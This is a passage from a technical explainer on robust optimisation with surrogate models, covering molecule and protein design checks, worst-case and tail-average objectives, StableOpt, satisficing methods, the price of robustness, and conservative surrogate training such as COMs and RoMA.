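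Three search programs then maximised the first forest's score. This score rose during the search, but the scores from both control forests levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches were exploiting quirks of the first forest and its training data. They suggested stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that this conclusion assumed, without testing it, that the forests would agree about ordinary high-scoring molecules. They repeated the experiment after withholding 10% of each dataset from the training of every forest. The forests already disagreed on these held-out molecules. In all three datasets, the average gap between the optimised score and the score from the separate-data forest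 was about 0.3 for the molecules with the highest optimised scores. In one dataset, even the highest-scoring held-out molecules, with optimised scores of 0.5 to 0.6, had control scores below 0.2.

They then used the held-out molecules to calculate the range of control scores to expect for each optimised score. The control scores during the searches never fell below this range, so the gap that Renz and colleagues found could have come entirely from the data and the classifiers. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules each, with 40 to 140 active ones, so two forests trained on different halves were unlikely to learn the same thing.

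Langevin and colleagues also built two tasks in which the forests agreed on held-out molecules. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves. For the other, they used more trees and required at least three molecules in each leaf. The large gap disappeared in both tasks.

This is good evidence that weak classifiers caused much of the original gap, but the search programs may also have contributed. The new tasks started the searches from held-out molecules, while Renz and colleagues had started from molecules chosen at random from a large database. That change alone could have kept the searches closer to the data. The pairing also made the two halves more alike, so the forests were more likely to share mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the molecules are active. Neither experiment tested the generated molecules in a laboratory. Langevin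 and colleagues accept that the searches may still exploit biases, and they found that some of the molecules the forests agreed on were chemically poor, with features such as long chains containing sulphur-sulphur bonds.

The two explanations also overlap. Taking the highest-scoring molecules from a held-out list is itself a small optimisation, so selection error should produce a gap there too. The disagreement matters mostly for choosing a remedy, which would be to stop the search earlier if the search causes the gap, or to improve the classifiers or collect more data if the classifiers cause it.

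The tester should first measure the usual gap between the score and the control score on ordinary held-out inputs. If held-out inputs with a score of 0.6 have control scores of about 0.2, a control score of 0.2 at x̂ is no sign that the search has exploited the model. However, a gap that large on ordinary inputs does mean that a score of 0.6 is not strong evidence of activity.

Many recent papers on molecule generation use a weaker check. Kajino (2023) describes the common practice of judging generated molecules with a predictor trained on the available data, and calls the result a plug-in estimate. *Graph Forward Distribution Matching for Molecular Inverse Design* (2026) also rescores the same molecules with two other types of model, and its method still ranks first. *Controllable Molecular Generative Foundation Models* (2026) runs a similar check with its own predictors. Both papers call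 these learned predictors "oracles" and conclude that their results are robust to the choice of oracle. But the replacement models learned from the same data as the originals, so the check can only rule out errors specific to one type of model and cannot confirm that the molecules have the predicted properties.

### Proteins designed through a structure predictor

The protein case does have laboratory results. AlphaFold2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence and gives a confidence score. Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used it as a surrogate to design proteins whose identical copies join into rings. They started from random sequences and made hundreds of mutations, guided by AlphaFold2's confidence and the symmetry of the predicted structure.

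Wicky and colleagues used bacteria to make 150 designs that had high confidence scores. Almost none produced a useful amount of soluble protein, and the median yield was 9 milligrams per litre of culture. None of the few slightly soluble designs had both the right number of copies and the expected type of structure. The team suspected that the search had overfitted the sequences to AlphaFold2.

They then kept the predicted shapes and used ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences likely to fold into a given shape, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each one. AlphaFold2 now only filtered a few dozen candidates, so there was much less opportunity to overfit. Of the 96 new designs they tested, 71 gave high yields, 50 had about the right size and at least 21 had the right number of copies. The median yield was 247 milligrams per litre. (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues (2022), in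 *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, report 73 soluble designs in what appears to be the same experiment.) The team solved crystal structures for seven designs, and all seven closely matched the predictions. Many of the shapes were therefore good, and the error was mainly in the sequences.

A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, was not confident about most of the original sequences but successfully predicted the structures of almost all the new ones. It would have given a useful warning about the original sequences. But the two sets of sequences came from different methods, so this comparison doesn't show how well a second predictor can tell good designs from bad ones made by the same method.

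Li, Vlachos and Bryant (2025), in *Design of linear and cyclic peptide binders from protein sequence information*, tested this more directly. They used a version of AlphaFold2 to design peptides (short chains of amino acids) that should bind to a particular protein, and checked them with AlphaFold-Multimer, a related network for groups of proteins. For each of 13 lengths, they made one peptide that both networks scored well and one that only the first did:

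| Scores | Peptides tested | Peptides that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Good from both networks | 13 | 5 |
| Good from the first, poor from the second | 13 | 2 |

(One figure caption in the paper gives 6 for the first row.) Li and colleagues describe this as a 2.5-fold improvement, but the numbers are small. If the second network's score were useless, a difference at least this large in its favour would still occur about 19% of the time.

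The check also gave false positives and a false negative. Eight peptides that both networks scored well either did not bind measurably or bound too weakly to count. At a length of 14, the peptide that the second network scored poorly did bind, and the one it scored well did not. These results do not support Li and colleagues' argument that two independently trained networks were unlikely to agree on a wrong answer.

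Newer design programs include such checks as standard. BindCraft optimises a binding protein through AlphaFold2's multimer version, then redesigns the parts of the sequence away from the binding surface. *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design* explains that BindCraft then checks the result with a version of AlphaFold2 that was never trained on groups of proteins. *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas, 2025) reports laboratory success rates of 10% to 100%. These results are much better than the 2022 failures, although binding a target and forming a ring are different tasks.

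Results from other users are also mixed but encouraging. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* (2025) reports strong binders for two sites, but no detectable binding for the peptides aimed at PD-1/PD-L1, an important target in cancer treatment. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* (2026) found that BindCraft had a higher success rate than another leading program on three targets, and gives stricter filtering as the probable reason.

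Combining predictors seems to help. Anthropic benchmarked filters on 3,532 existing designs, of which 391 (11%) had bound in experiments, and reports that the combination of two structure predictors, ESMFold2 and Protenix v2, filtered best. But structure predictors mostly learn from the same public archive of known structures, so they can share errors. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, an April 2026 preprint, notes that most designed binders still fail in the laboratory and that the usual structural scores do not reliably predict which will succeed.

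Computer scores alone can also make a design program look better than it is. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* (2026) raises the possibility that programs like BindCraft appear to lead partly because they use the same predictor for the search and the final filter. Counting the designs that bind in the laboratory avoids this problem.

### From the test results to a decision

The table below combines the perturbation test with the other checks. A score from other models counts as "high" if it is normal for held-out inputs with the same prediction. The table covers a single solution, and confirming one gives little evidence about the surrogate's next choice. Assessing how reliable the surrogate's choices are requires a statistical audit over many selections.

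| Predicted fall | Other models' scores at x̂ | Oracle results | Likely diagnosis | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High or low | As predicted at x̂ and nearby | Real broad peak (A) | Use the solution |
| Large | High or low | As predicted at x̂, much lower nearby | Real narrow peak (B) | Control the input more tightly, or choose a broader peak |
| Large | High or low | As predicted at x̂, almost as high nearby | Real peak that the surrogate makes too narrow | Use the solution, and refit with the new results |
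| Small | High or low | As predicted at x̂, much lower nearby | Real peak that the surrogate makes too broad | Treat it as a narrow peak, and refit |
| Large | Low | Far too low at x̂ and nearby | False narrow peak (C) | Add the results to the data, refit and search again |
| Small | Low | Far too low at x̂ and nearby | False broad peak that other models lack | Add the results, refit and search again |
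| Large or small | High | Far too low at x̂ and nearby | Error that the models share (possible at C or D) | Look for faults in the data and missing inputs before refitting |
| Large or small | High or low | Far too low at x̂, high at a neighbour | Real peak in slightly the wrong place | Evaluate more points around the better neighbour |
| Large | High or low | None available | B or C | Choose another candidate unless the input can be controlled tightly and x̂ can be tested first |
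| Small | Low | None available | Possibly D, or a real peak that few measurements support | Prefer a candidate with higher control scores |
| Small | High | None available | A or D | Get at least one true evaluation before relying on the solution |

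## How to search for a solution that tolerates perturbations

A perturbation test can reject a fragile solution, but it does not find a better one. A robust search looks for one by including the perturbations in the objective, so that a candidate's score accounts for inputs that are off target. On a surrogate, this protects only against implementation error, not model error. In the four-bump example, the robust search chose a broad peak that existed only in the surrogate.

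### Worst case, average or tail

Before starting the search, the user has to choose what to maximise. The usual choices are:

- the worst-case value
- the average value, E[f̂(x + δ)], for a given probability distribution of δ
- the tail average, which is the mean of f̂(x + δ) over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

They can give different answers for the same surrogate. Suppose the kiln's two predicted peaks, at 1,240 °C and 1,180 °C, are both parabolas, and the temperature errors are normal with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The kiln then misses its setting by more than 10 °C only about once in 1,200 firings.

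| Predicted strength | 1,240 °C | 1,180 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on target | 100 | 92 |
| Average | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Average of the worst 10% | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| Worst case within 10 °C | 60 | 88 |

A firm that maximises the average fires at 1,240 °C, and a firm that maximises either of the other two fires at 1,180 °C.

Optimising for the worst case requires a set of possible errors but not their probabilities. The result is misleading when the set includes combinations of errors that practically never happen, because one such combination can then determine the design.

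Calculating the average outcome requires a full probability distribution for the errors. The average's weakness is that good outcomes offset bad ones. Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues point out in *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization* (2026) that a high expected value does not guarantee that the solution meets a required minimum.

The tail average, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, equals the overall average if the tail includes every outcome and approaches the worst case as the tail shrinks. But it depends most on rare errors, for which data are scarcest. With 200 recorded firings, the worst 1% is two firings. The best temperature can also depend on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation were 2 °C instead of 3 °C, the tail averages would be 93.0 at 1,240 °C and 91.3 at 1,180 °C, and the firm should switch to the narrow peak.

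Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) showed how to maximise a tail average without sorting the outcomes at every step. For the worst share q, it equals the highest value, over all numbers v, of

v − E[max(0, v − f̂(x + δ))] / q

A program can therefore search over x and v together with ordinary gradient methods. It replaces the expectation with a mean over, say, 500 random perturbations, and uses the same 500 for every x so that differences in the draws don't affect comparisons. The search will still favour inputs that happen to do well on those 500, which is another form of selection error. The user should therefore score the final solution again on fresh draws.

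Ullah (2023), in *Model-assisted robust optimization for continuous black-box problems*, lists further objectives, including minimising the standard deviation of the outcome. Used alone, this objective can favour a consistently bad solution, such as a kiln setting that breaks every piece. Maximising the average minus the standard deviation avoids this problem, but someone must choose how heavily to weight the standard deviation.

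Another objective is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the result and the best result obtainable under the same error. Ullah considers it elegant but warns that it needs so many nested searches that it is infeasible even with a modest number of inputs. For implementation error, it is also usually equivalent to maximising the worst case. Someone who knew the error δ in advance could aim at x* − δ and hit the true peak x*, so the best obtainable result is f(x*) whatever the error. The exception is when the peak is so close to the edge of the allowed region that x* − δ falls outside it.

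None of these objectives changes which solution is chosen if perturbations do equal harm at every input. With a linear surrogate with weights w, the worst perturbation of size ε worsens the predicted objective by ε‖w‖ at every input, so the robust optimum is the same as the nominal one unless limits on the input make them differ. A robust search therefore needs a surrogate that can represent differences in steepness or curvature between inputs.

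### Moving away from the worst neighbours

Maximising the average only requires averaging gradients over the sampled perturbations. The worst case is harder, because the worst perturbation changes as x moves. Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo (2010), in *Robust Optimization for Unconstrained Simulation-Based Problems*, devised a local search for this. It works on any function for which a program can compute values and gradients, whether that is a surrogate or a full simulation. In terms of maximisation, it works as follows:

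1. Run several gradient searches around the current design x for perturbations of length at most ε that give low values. Keep all the bad ones, not only the worst.
2. Look for a direction d that points away from all of them, by making β as low as possible subject to ‖d‖ ≤ 1 and d·δ ≤ β for every bad perturbation δ.
3. If β is negative, move x along d until none of the recorded bad points is inside the new ball of radius ε, then go back to step 1.
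4. If there is no such direction, drop the less harmful perturbations from the list and try again. Stop when no direction points away from even the worst ones.

Step 2 is a second-order cone program, a convex problem in which some constraints limit the length of a vector. Standard solvers handle such programs quickly.

The method is based on a theorem about the worst perturbations δ*. If f is smooth, a small move along d raises the worst-case value exactly when d·δ* is negative for every δ* and the gradient of f at each x + δ* is not zero. To see why, take a worst perturbation on the edge of the ball. The gradient there must point straight back towards x, because otherwise a slide along the edge would reach a lower value. So

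∇f(x + δ*) = −c δ*, with c ≥ 0

When x moves a short distance t along d, the value at its worst neighbour changes by about −tc(d·δ*), which is a gain if d·δ* is negative and c is not zero. If there are several worst neighbours, the worst-case value rises only as fast as the smallest of their gains, so the move has to produce a gain at every one of them.

The ceramics surrogate from the perturbation test is an example. Its prediction falls faster when the firing is too hot or too long than when it is too cool or too short. The errors in temperature and time are again in units of their tolerance, and the perturbation set is the circle of radius √2 through the corners of the tolerance box. At the original setting, the worst perturbation is (1, 1), too hot and too long, which gives 70 megapascals. The opposite perturbation, (−1, −1), gives 88. The search therefore moves the setting towards cooler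 and shorter firings, which raises the value on the hot side and lowers it on the cool side until both are 83.8. The search stops there because the two worst perturbations point in opposite directions, and no direction leads away from both.

The new setting is about 3.5 °C cooler and 2 minutes shorter than the old one. If the kiln matches it exactly, the predicted strength is 95.8 instead of 100, but the predicted worst case is 13.8 higher than before. The search stayed near the same peak and moved the setting away from the steep side.

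Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo prove that the search reaches the global robust optimum if f is smooth and concave with a bounded set of maxima, and if the step sizes shrink towards zero but sum to infinity. (They state the result for minimising a convex cost.) The proof assumes that the search finds the worst perturbations at every step. This can be difficult even when f is concave, because a concave function can have several local minima on the edge of a ball.

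Without concavity, the search can stop at a robust local optimum, where no small move helps even though a much better design exists elsewhere. The authors warn that some of these optima are bad designs. For example, suppose a deep pit lies well inside the ball around x. The gradient at the bottom is zero, and the pit stays inside the ball after a small move of x, so the worst-case value does not change. The theorem then gives no improving direction, although a move of length ε might avoid the pit entirely. The long steps in the practical version of the algorithm and starting from several designs both help with this.

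Their main application was an arrangement of 50 small cylinders that scatter electromagnetic waves. Each cylinder has two coordinates, so the design has 100 inputs, and the cost measures how far the scattered pattern is from a target. Starting from a design that an ordinary search had already optimised, the robust search found another with a significantly lower worst-case cost and practically the same nominal cost. This suggests that the first design was more fragile than it needed to be. The worst-case costs are estimates, because gradient searches in 100 dimensions can miss the worst perturbation.

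### Where to measure next

A robust search evaluates far more points than an ordinary one. If it visits 1,000 designs and tests each with ten gradient searches of 100 steps, it needs a million evaluations. A surrogate can run these in minutes, far faster than a laboratory could.

Ullah runs a planned set of experiments spread evenly over the input space, fits one surrogate, and runs a standard optimiser on the surrogate's robust objective. This is simple and works with any of the objectives above, but it may use many measurements on regions that turn out not to matter. StableOpt, the algorithm Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues (2018) present in *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, instead uses the model to choose each measurement.

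It relies on a Gaussian process, which gives a range of plausible values for f at every input as well as a prediction. The modeller chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which sets how strongly the values at two inputs should correlate. A common one is exp(−d²/2l²), the same formula as for the correlated errors above. After some measurements y, the prediction μ and its standard deviation s are

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

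s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, K holds the kernel values among the measured inputs, I is the identity matrix and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The value of s(x) is small near the data and large far from it. The algorithm uses an upper bound μ(x) + b s(x) and a lower bound μ(x) − b s(x), with b large enough that f probably lies between them everywhere.

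Each round of StableOpt has three steps:

1. Choose the input x̃ whose lowest upper bound within distance ε is highest.
2. Choose the perturbation δ, of length at most ε, that leads from x̃ to the lowest lower bound.
3. Measure f at x̃ + δ, and update the model.

The choice of x̃ is optimistic and the choice of δ is pessimistic. Suppose a coffee company is choosing between roasting at 210 °C and at 230 °C, and the roaster can be off by 5 °C either way. The model gives these bounds for the flavour score:

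| Temperature | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 205 °C | 78 | 90 |
| 210 °C | 84 | 96 |
| 215 °C | 70 | 94 |
| 225 °C | 40 | 85 |
| 230 °C | 92 | 99 |
| 235 °C | 35 | 88 |

A standard search, which measures wherever the upper bound is highest, would roast a batch at 230 °C. StableOpt compares the lowest upper bounds, which are 90 around 210 °C and 85 around 230 °C, and picks 210 °C. Around 210 °C the lowest lower bound is 70, at 215 °C, so the company roasts its next batch at 215 °C. If that batch scores 90 and narrows the bounds there to between 87 and 93, the weakest point around 210 °C is now 205 °C, and the company roasts there next. (For simplicity, this ignores the effect of each batch on the bounds at other temperatures.)

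Bogunovic and colleagues measure success by the ε-regret, which is the best possible worst-case value minus the worst-case value of the chosen input:

r(x) = max over x′ of [min f(x′ + δ)] − min f(x + δ)

The minima are over all δ of length at most ε. In the coffee example, the best possible worst case is at most 90 and the worst case at 210 °C is at least 70, so the regret is at most 20. After the first batch, it is at most 90 − 78 = 12. In general, the regret of x̃ is at most the gap between the bounds at the point that StableOpt measures. If the regret could be large, the value at that point must be uncertain, and measuring it will reduce the uncertainty. This is the central step of the proof that the algorithm works.

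After T rounds, StableOpt reports whichever of its choices x̃ had the highest pessimistic worst case. With high probability the regret is at most η once

T / (b² γ) ≥ 8 / [η² log(1 + σ⁻²)]

where γ is the most information that T measurements could give about f. For the kernel above and p inputs, the number of measurements required grows no faster than roughly

(1/η²) (log 1/η)²ᵖ

They also prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than the order of

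(σ²/η²) (log B/η)^(p/2)

where B is a limit on how complicated f can be, measured by a norm that belongs to the kernel. Both formulas imply that halving the regret takes at least about four times as many measurements.

Bogunovic and colleagues describe the two bounds as nearly matching. This is fair if the number of inputs is small and fixed, but with ten inputs and η = 0.01, the logarithmic factor is about 2 × 10¹³ in the upper bound (exponent 2p = 20) and about 2,000 in the lower bound (exponent p/2 = 5, with B = 1). Users cannot work out from either bound how many measurements to plan for.

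The proof of the lower bound shows why robust search is hard. It uses functions that are flat except for one narrow valley, which makes every input within ε of it a poor solution because a perturbation could push the input into the valley. The algorithm has to be fairly sure that there is no valley within ε of its solution. But a valley 0.1 wide in each of three dimensions can be in about 1,000 places, and a measurement in one of them gives almost no information about the others. In ordinary optimisation, the hard functions are instead flat except for one narrow bump that the search has to find. Such a bump is irrelevant to a robust search, since a perturbation would push the solution off it.

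### StableOpt's experiments

The clearest experiment uses a two-input polynomial from the paper by Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo, with its sign reversed. The allowed region is about 4 by 5, and perturbations can be any length up to 0.5.

| Solution | Value without error | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal optimum, (2.82, 4.0) | 20.82 | −22.34 |
| Robust optimum, (−0.195, 0.284) | 0.78 | −4.33 |

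The value 0.78 comes from inserting the coordinates into the polynomial. The nominal optimum therefore has an ε-regret of 18. Bogunovic and colleagues gave StableOpt and four other methods the same ten random starting points and 100 further measurements, and repeated this 100 times. StableOpt had by far the lowest average regret. In the later rounds, the other methods returned points close to the nominal optimum.

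Some of those methods were partly robust. One used equally optimistic estimates for the input and the perturbation, and measured the chosen input itself rather than the nearby input expected to perform worst. Another measured the same inputs as an ordinary search would, and applied the robust criterion only when choosing which solution to report. Their poor results suggest that a robust search needs the right measurements as well as the right objective.

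But the setting was favourable. Before the search began, the team fitted the model's kernel to 500 extra points, all with values above −15, so the effective budget was much larger than 110 measurements. The algorithm also knew the exact limit on the perturbation. All the methods fixed b at 2 because the theoretical value is too cautious in practice, which means the theorem does not guarantee the results of these runs.

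StableOpt can also protect against unknown conditions, by choosing the worst condition in each round instead of the worst perturbation. In one test, a robot had to push an object using a single position and duration that would work for either of two possible targets. Over 30 random pairs of targets and 100 rounds, StableOpt did noticeably better than the other methods except in some of the earliest rounds. In another test, each method had to find the group of films whose lowest-rated film, for a given user, had the highest rating. With 1,682 films in 80 groups and 500 test users, StableOpt was the only one of three methods to find the best group. The "true" ratings in this test were predictions from a fitted model, so the result is evidence about the search and not about what people enjoy.

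All of this depends on the kernel. If the real function has valleys much narrower than the length scale, the lower bounds will be too high between the measurements, and nothing will direct StableOpt to sample there. The algorithm's first step can also be hard to compute because it is itself a worst-case search. For continuous inputs, Bogunovic and colleagues suggest applying the local search of Bertsimas, Nohadani and Teo to the upper bound.

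### When nobody knows the size of the error

StableOpt requires the user to set ε. In *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks*, Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2025) argue that users often don't know the right value. If they set ε too high, the solution gives up too much value, and if they set it too low, the protection fails. Users can instead set a threshold τ for an acceptable result and look for the input whose result stays acceptable under the largest perturbation. Economists use Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for seeking an acceptable result rather than the best one.

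The critical ε from the perturbation test is the size of the largest perturbation that an input tolerates. In the kiln example, with a threshold τ of 90 megapascals, the critical ε is 5 °C for the narrow peak and 7.1 °C for the broad one, so the firm picks the broad peak. With a threshold of 91.5 megapascals, it is 4.6 °C for the narrow peak and 3.5 °C for the broad one, so the firm picks the narrow peak. The method removes the need to guess ε. The choice of peak can be just as sensitive to τ, but people often know τ because a customer or a regulator has set it.

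A drawback of the critical ε is that it ignores what happens beyond it. Saday and colleagues also study a measure called fragility, the smallest k for which

f(x + δ) ≥ τ − k‖δ‖ for every possible δ

If the predicted strength never falls below 50 megapascals and τ is 90, the fragility is 3.6 megapascals per degree at the narrow peak and 1.2 at the broad one. At the broad peak, the predicted strength is therefore at least 90 − 1.2‖δ‖ megapascals for an error δ of any size. Both measures are special cases of a general formula in which the guaranteed value can fall along a curve instead of a straight line as the error grows.

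The paper gives an algorithm for each measure, AdveRS-1 for fragility and AdveRS-2 for the critical ε. Both replace f with its upper bound from a Gaussian process and try the input that looks best. An adversary moves every trial during the search, and the algorithm observes where the trial ended up. If the adversary can always force the worse of two options, no algorithm will ever see the better one. Saday and colleagues report that their algorithms met the threshold more reliably than the usual robust methods, especially when those methods had the wrong perturbation set. The tests included a simulator for managing diabetes.

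Kinnunen and colleagues also use the critical ε, but they assume that inputs can be controlled exactly during the search and that errors begin only after deployment. In their example, professionals develop a cake recipe with accurate scales, and other people then use it with unreliable ovens. Their algorithm draws plausible versions of f from the Gaussian process, finds the most robust acceptable input in each, and then measures f where the result should give the most information about that input and its critical ε.

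The algorithm mostly chooses measurements near the boundary where f equals the threshold, because the critical ε depends on the distance to that boundary and not on the values of f well inside it. On the paper's illustrative problem, it did far better than AdveRS-2, which used up measurements inside the acceptable region. AdveRS-2 was given the true limit on the perturbation, but the comparison still favours the new algorithm because AdveRS-2 was designed for inputs that move during the search. With three inputs, the new algorithm took an average of 2.4 seconds to choose each measurement, about three times as long as an ordinary search, but this difference is negligible if each measurement takes a day.

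Kinnunen and colleagues contrast their method's exact control during the search with earlier worst-case methods. The contrast holds for AdveRS-2 but not for StableOpt, which selects its own perturbations and measures exactly at the intended points. StableOpt differs from their method in its objective, which fixes ε and maximises the value.

*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), which appeared in the same month, also chooses the measurements expected to give the most information about the best robust decision. It argues that earlier robust methods dealt with inference or optimisation but neglected the choice of data. This understates what StableOpt does, because StableOpt's pessimistic step is a rule for choosing data. Measuring the expected information directly may well be more efficient, but these methods are too new for independent comparisons.

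### What protection costs

Engineers have long complained that robust solutions are too conservative. Soyster's 1973 method for linear programs protects against every coefficient taking its worst value at once. With hundreds of coefficients whose errors are independent, this practically never happens, so the solution gives up objective value unnecessarily.

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, let the user choose how much to protect. Suppose a constraint requires Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b, and each of its n coefficients can be off by up to âⱼ. The user sets a budget Γ between 0 and n and requires

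Σ aⱼxⱼ + (the sum of the Γ largest values of âⱼ|xⱼ|) ≤ b

If the three possible errors in a constraint are worth 5, 3 and 1, a budget of 1 reserves 5 units, a budget of 2 reserves 8, and a budget of 3, which is full protection, reserves 9. A budget of 1.5 reserves 5 plus half of 3. The protected problem can still be written as a linear program, so it remains easy to solve. (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's approach, which limits the overall length of the error, leads to a cone program instead.)

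The constraint always holds if at most Γ coefficients change. If all of them change, but independently and with positive and negative errors equally likely, the probability of breaking the constraint is at most

exp(−Γ² / 2n)

For a 1% limit, this requires a budget of 9.6 out of 10 coefficients, 43 out of 200, or 304 out of 10,000. The fraction the user has to protect against shrinks as the number of coefficients n grows, because the combined effect of random changes grows only as √n, while that of coordinated changes grows as n.

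The simplest test was to choose, from 200 items, the set with the highest total value within a weight limit of 4,000 units. Each item's estimated weight was between 20 and 29 units and could be wrong by up to 10%.

| Budget Γ | Total value | Loss | Limit on the probability of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | none | no useful limit |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.5% | 0.57% |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

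The 0.57% comes from a sharper version of the bound; the simple formula gives 3.4%. If the errors are independent, the budget of 36.8 is the best trade-off, because full protection gives up more than three times as much objective value to remove a risk that is already below 1%.

The probability bound fails if the errors are not independent. Suppose all the weights come from one faulty scale and are 5% too low. A load with a nominal weight of 3,900 is then about 195 units too heavy. The budget of 36.8 reserves at most 107 units for errors, so the load is over the limit even though every weight is within its stated tolerance. Only full protection, which had looked wasteful, would have covered this error.

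Conservatism is also a smaller problem than the complaint suggests. In this example, even full protection against 10% errors worsens the objective by just 5.5%, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's robust NETLIB solutions were at most 1% worse with protection against 0.1% errors.

But the loss in objective value from choosing a robust solution is not always small. For the polynomial in the StableOpt experiments, the robust optimum is 20 units below the nominal optimum's value of 20.8. The loss is this large because the narrow peak is much higher than anything in the safer areas, and the errors are large compared with the peak's width. So neither side is right in general, and users have to work out the loss for their own problem.

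The way to do this is to repeat the robust search for several sizes of error. For the ceramics surrogate, the results are:

| Largest error | Predicted strength at the robust setting, no error | Worst case there | Worst case at the original setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 99.1 | 93.1 | 90 |
| Full tolerance | 95.8 | 83.8 | 70 |
| Twice the tolerance | 89.4 | 65.4 | 30 |

Every megapascal the firm gives up raises its worst case by 3.3 megapascals. This comparison overstates the loss, because it assumes the kiln hits each setting exactly. If the temperature and time errors are independent and equally likely to be anywhere within their tolerances, the average predicted strength is 95.2 megapascals at the original setting and 94.8 at the setting that protects against the full tolerance. The firm would then give up about 0.3 megapascals on average for a worst case that is nearly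 14 megapascals higher.

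## How to train a model that is harder to exploit

A modeller can change how the surrogate is trained so that it has fewer false peaks, whereas a robust search leaves the surrogate unchanged. Researchers have tried several offline methods, which include lowering the predictions along the search path, smoothing the model, making its predictions less sensitive to its weights, and training it on the order or slope of the measured values instead of the values themselves.

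### Lowering predictions where the search goes

In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues train the surrogate against the kind of search that will later exploit it. During training, a short gradient ascent on the current model starts from each data point x and ends at some input x⁺. The loss is

½ E[(f̂(x) − y)²] + λ (E[f̂(x⁺)] − E[f̂(x)])

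The first term is the usual squared error. The second lowers the predictions at the inputs the ascent found and raises them at the data, and λ sets its weight. The training loop is:

1. Draw a batch of data and run a fixed number of ascent steps from each input.
2. Update the model's weights to reduce the loss, treating the endpoints x⁺ as fixed.
3. Raise λ if the predictions at the endpoints exceed those at the data by more than a set limit, and lower λ otherwise.
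4. Go back to step 1, where the ascent now looks for overestimates in the updated model.

A short calculation shows how much the penalty changes the predictions. Let p(x) be how often x occurs in the data and q(x) how often the ascent ends there. For a model flexible enough to fit anything, the loss is lowest at

f̂(x) = y − λ (q(x)/p(x) − 1)

If λ is 0.5 and the ascent ends at an input three times as often as it appears in the data, the prediction there falls by 1. Outside the data, p(x) is zero and no measurement limits how far the prediction falls, so it keeps falling until the ascent no longer ends there.

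In the farm example, the measured gains were 0, 9, 16 and 21 at fertiliser doses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose a flexible surrogate fits these points and keeps rising beyond them, so that the search would choose a dose of 10, where the true gain is zero. The penalty lowers the predictions for doses above 3 until the ascent stops at 3. The farm then gets a gain of 21, well above zero but below the 25 available at a dose of 5. The penalty also distorts the fit. With λ = 0.5 and every ascent ending at 3, the four predictions become 0.5, 9.5, 16.5 and 19.5. If λ were above 1.25, the model would predict a higher gain at a dose of 2 than at 3.

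*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that the penalty covers only inputs within a few ascent steps of the data, a small part of the space where the model could be wrong. But the model needs to be accurate only where the optimiser goes, and a final search that starts from the data and takes a similar number of steps will visit similar inputs. The objection is more serious if the final search is much longer or uses a different kind of optimiser from the one used in training.

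### Smoothing the model

*RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) presents a two-stage method intended to remove the narrow false peaks that gradient ascent tends to find.

In the first stage, they add random noise δ to the inputs and train for the worst small change in the weights θ:

minimise over θ the highest value, over θ̃ near θ, of E[(f̂(x + δ; θ̃) − y)²]

Here "near" means that each layer's weights change by at most a small fraction of their overall length (0.05% or 0.5% in the experiments). The noise makes the model predict similar values for neighbouring inputs. The weight changes favour models whose fit does not depend on exact weights. Earlier work on image classifiers had found that such models resist attack better.

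The first stage smooths the model only near the data, so the second stage adapts it during the search. Before each ascent step, the method looks for weights near θ that make the slope at the current candidate as small as possible, with a penalty for changing the prediction there. It then takes the step using the adapted model. A 0.5% change in the weights could change a linear model's slope by only 0.5%, but it can change a network's slope by more because large terms may nearly cancel. On a task of controlling a simulated hopping robot, the first stage gave a large improvement over input noise alone, and the adaptation added a little more.

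Smoothing can also erase a real peak. If the data are dense and evenly spread, a flexible model trained with normal noise of standard deviation σ learns a local average of f. A bump of height h and width w then shrinks to a height of

h w / √(w² + σ²)

Suppose bad measurements had created the two false peaks, C and D, in the four-bump example. With σ = 0.2, the heights become:

| Peak | True value at the centre | Height before smoothing | Height after smoothing |
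|---|---|---|---|
| A (real, broad) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| B (real, narrow) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| C (false, narrow) | about 0 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| D (false, broad) | about 0 | 1.1 | 1.08 |

Smoothing stops the search from picking C, but it hides B just as thoroughly, so the search now picks D. Whether losing B matters depends on the size of the machine's input error. The smoothed height is the average value someone would get if that error had a standard deviation of 0.2, and in that case B is a poor choice. If the standard deviation were 0.02, B would be worth 0.98 on average, and smoothing would have discarded the best solution. The noise in training should therefore be no larger than the expected implementation error, unless the modeller has good reason to think that f has no narrow peaks.

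### Penalising sensitivity to the weights

Two later methods add a penalty to the training of almost any surrogate. Both use the average prediction over the dataset,

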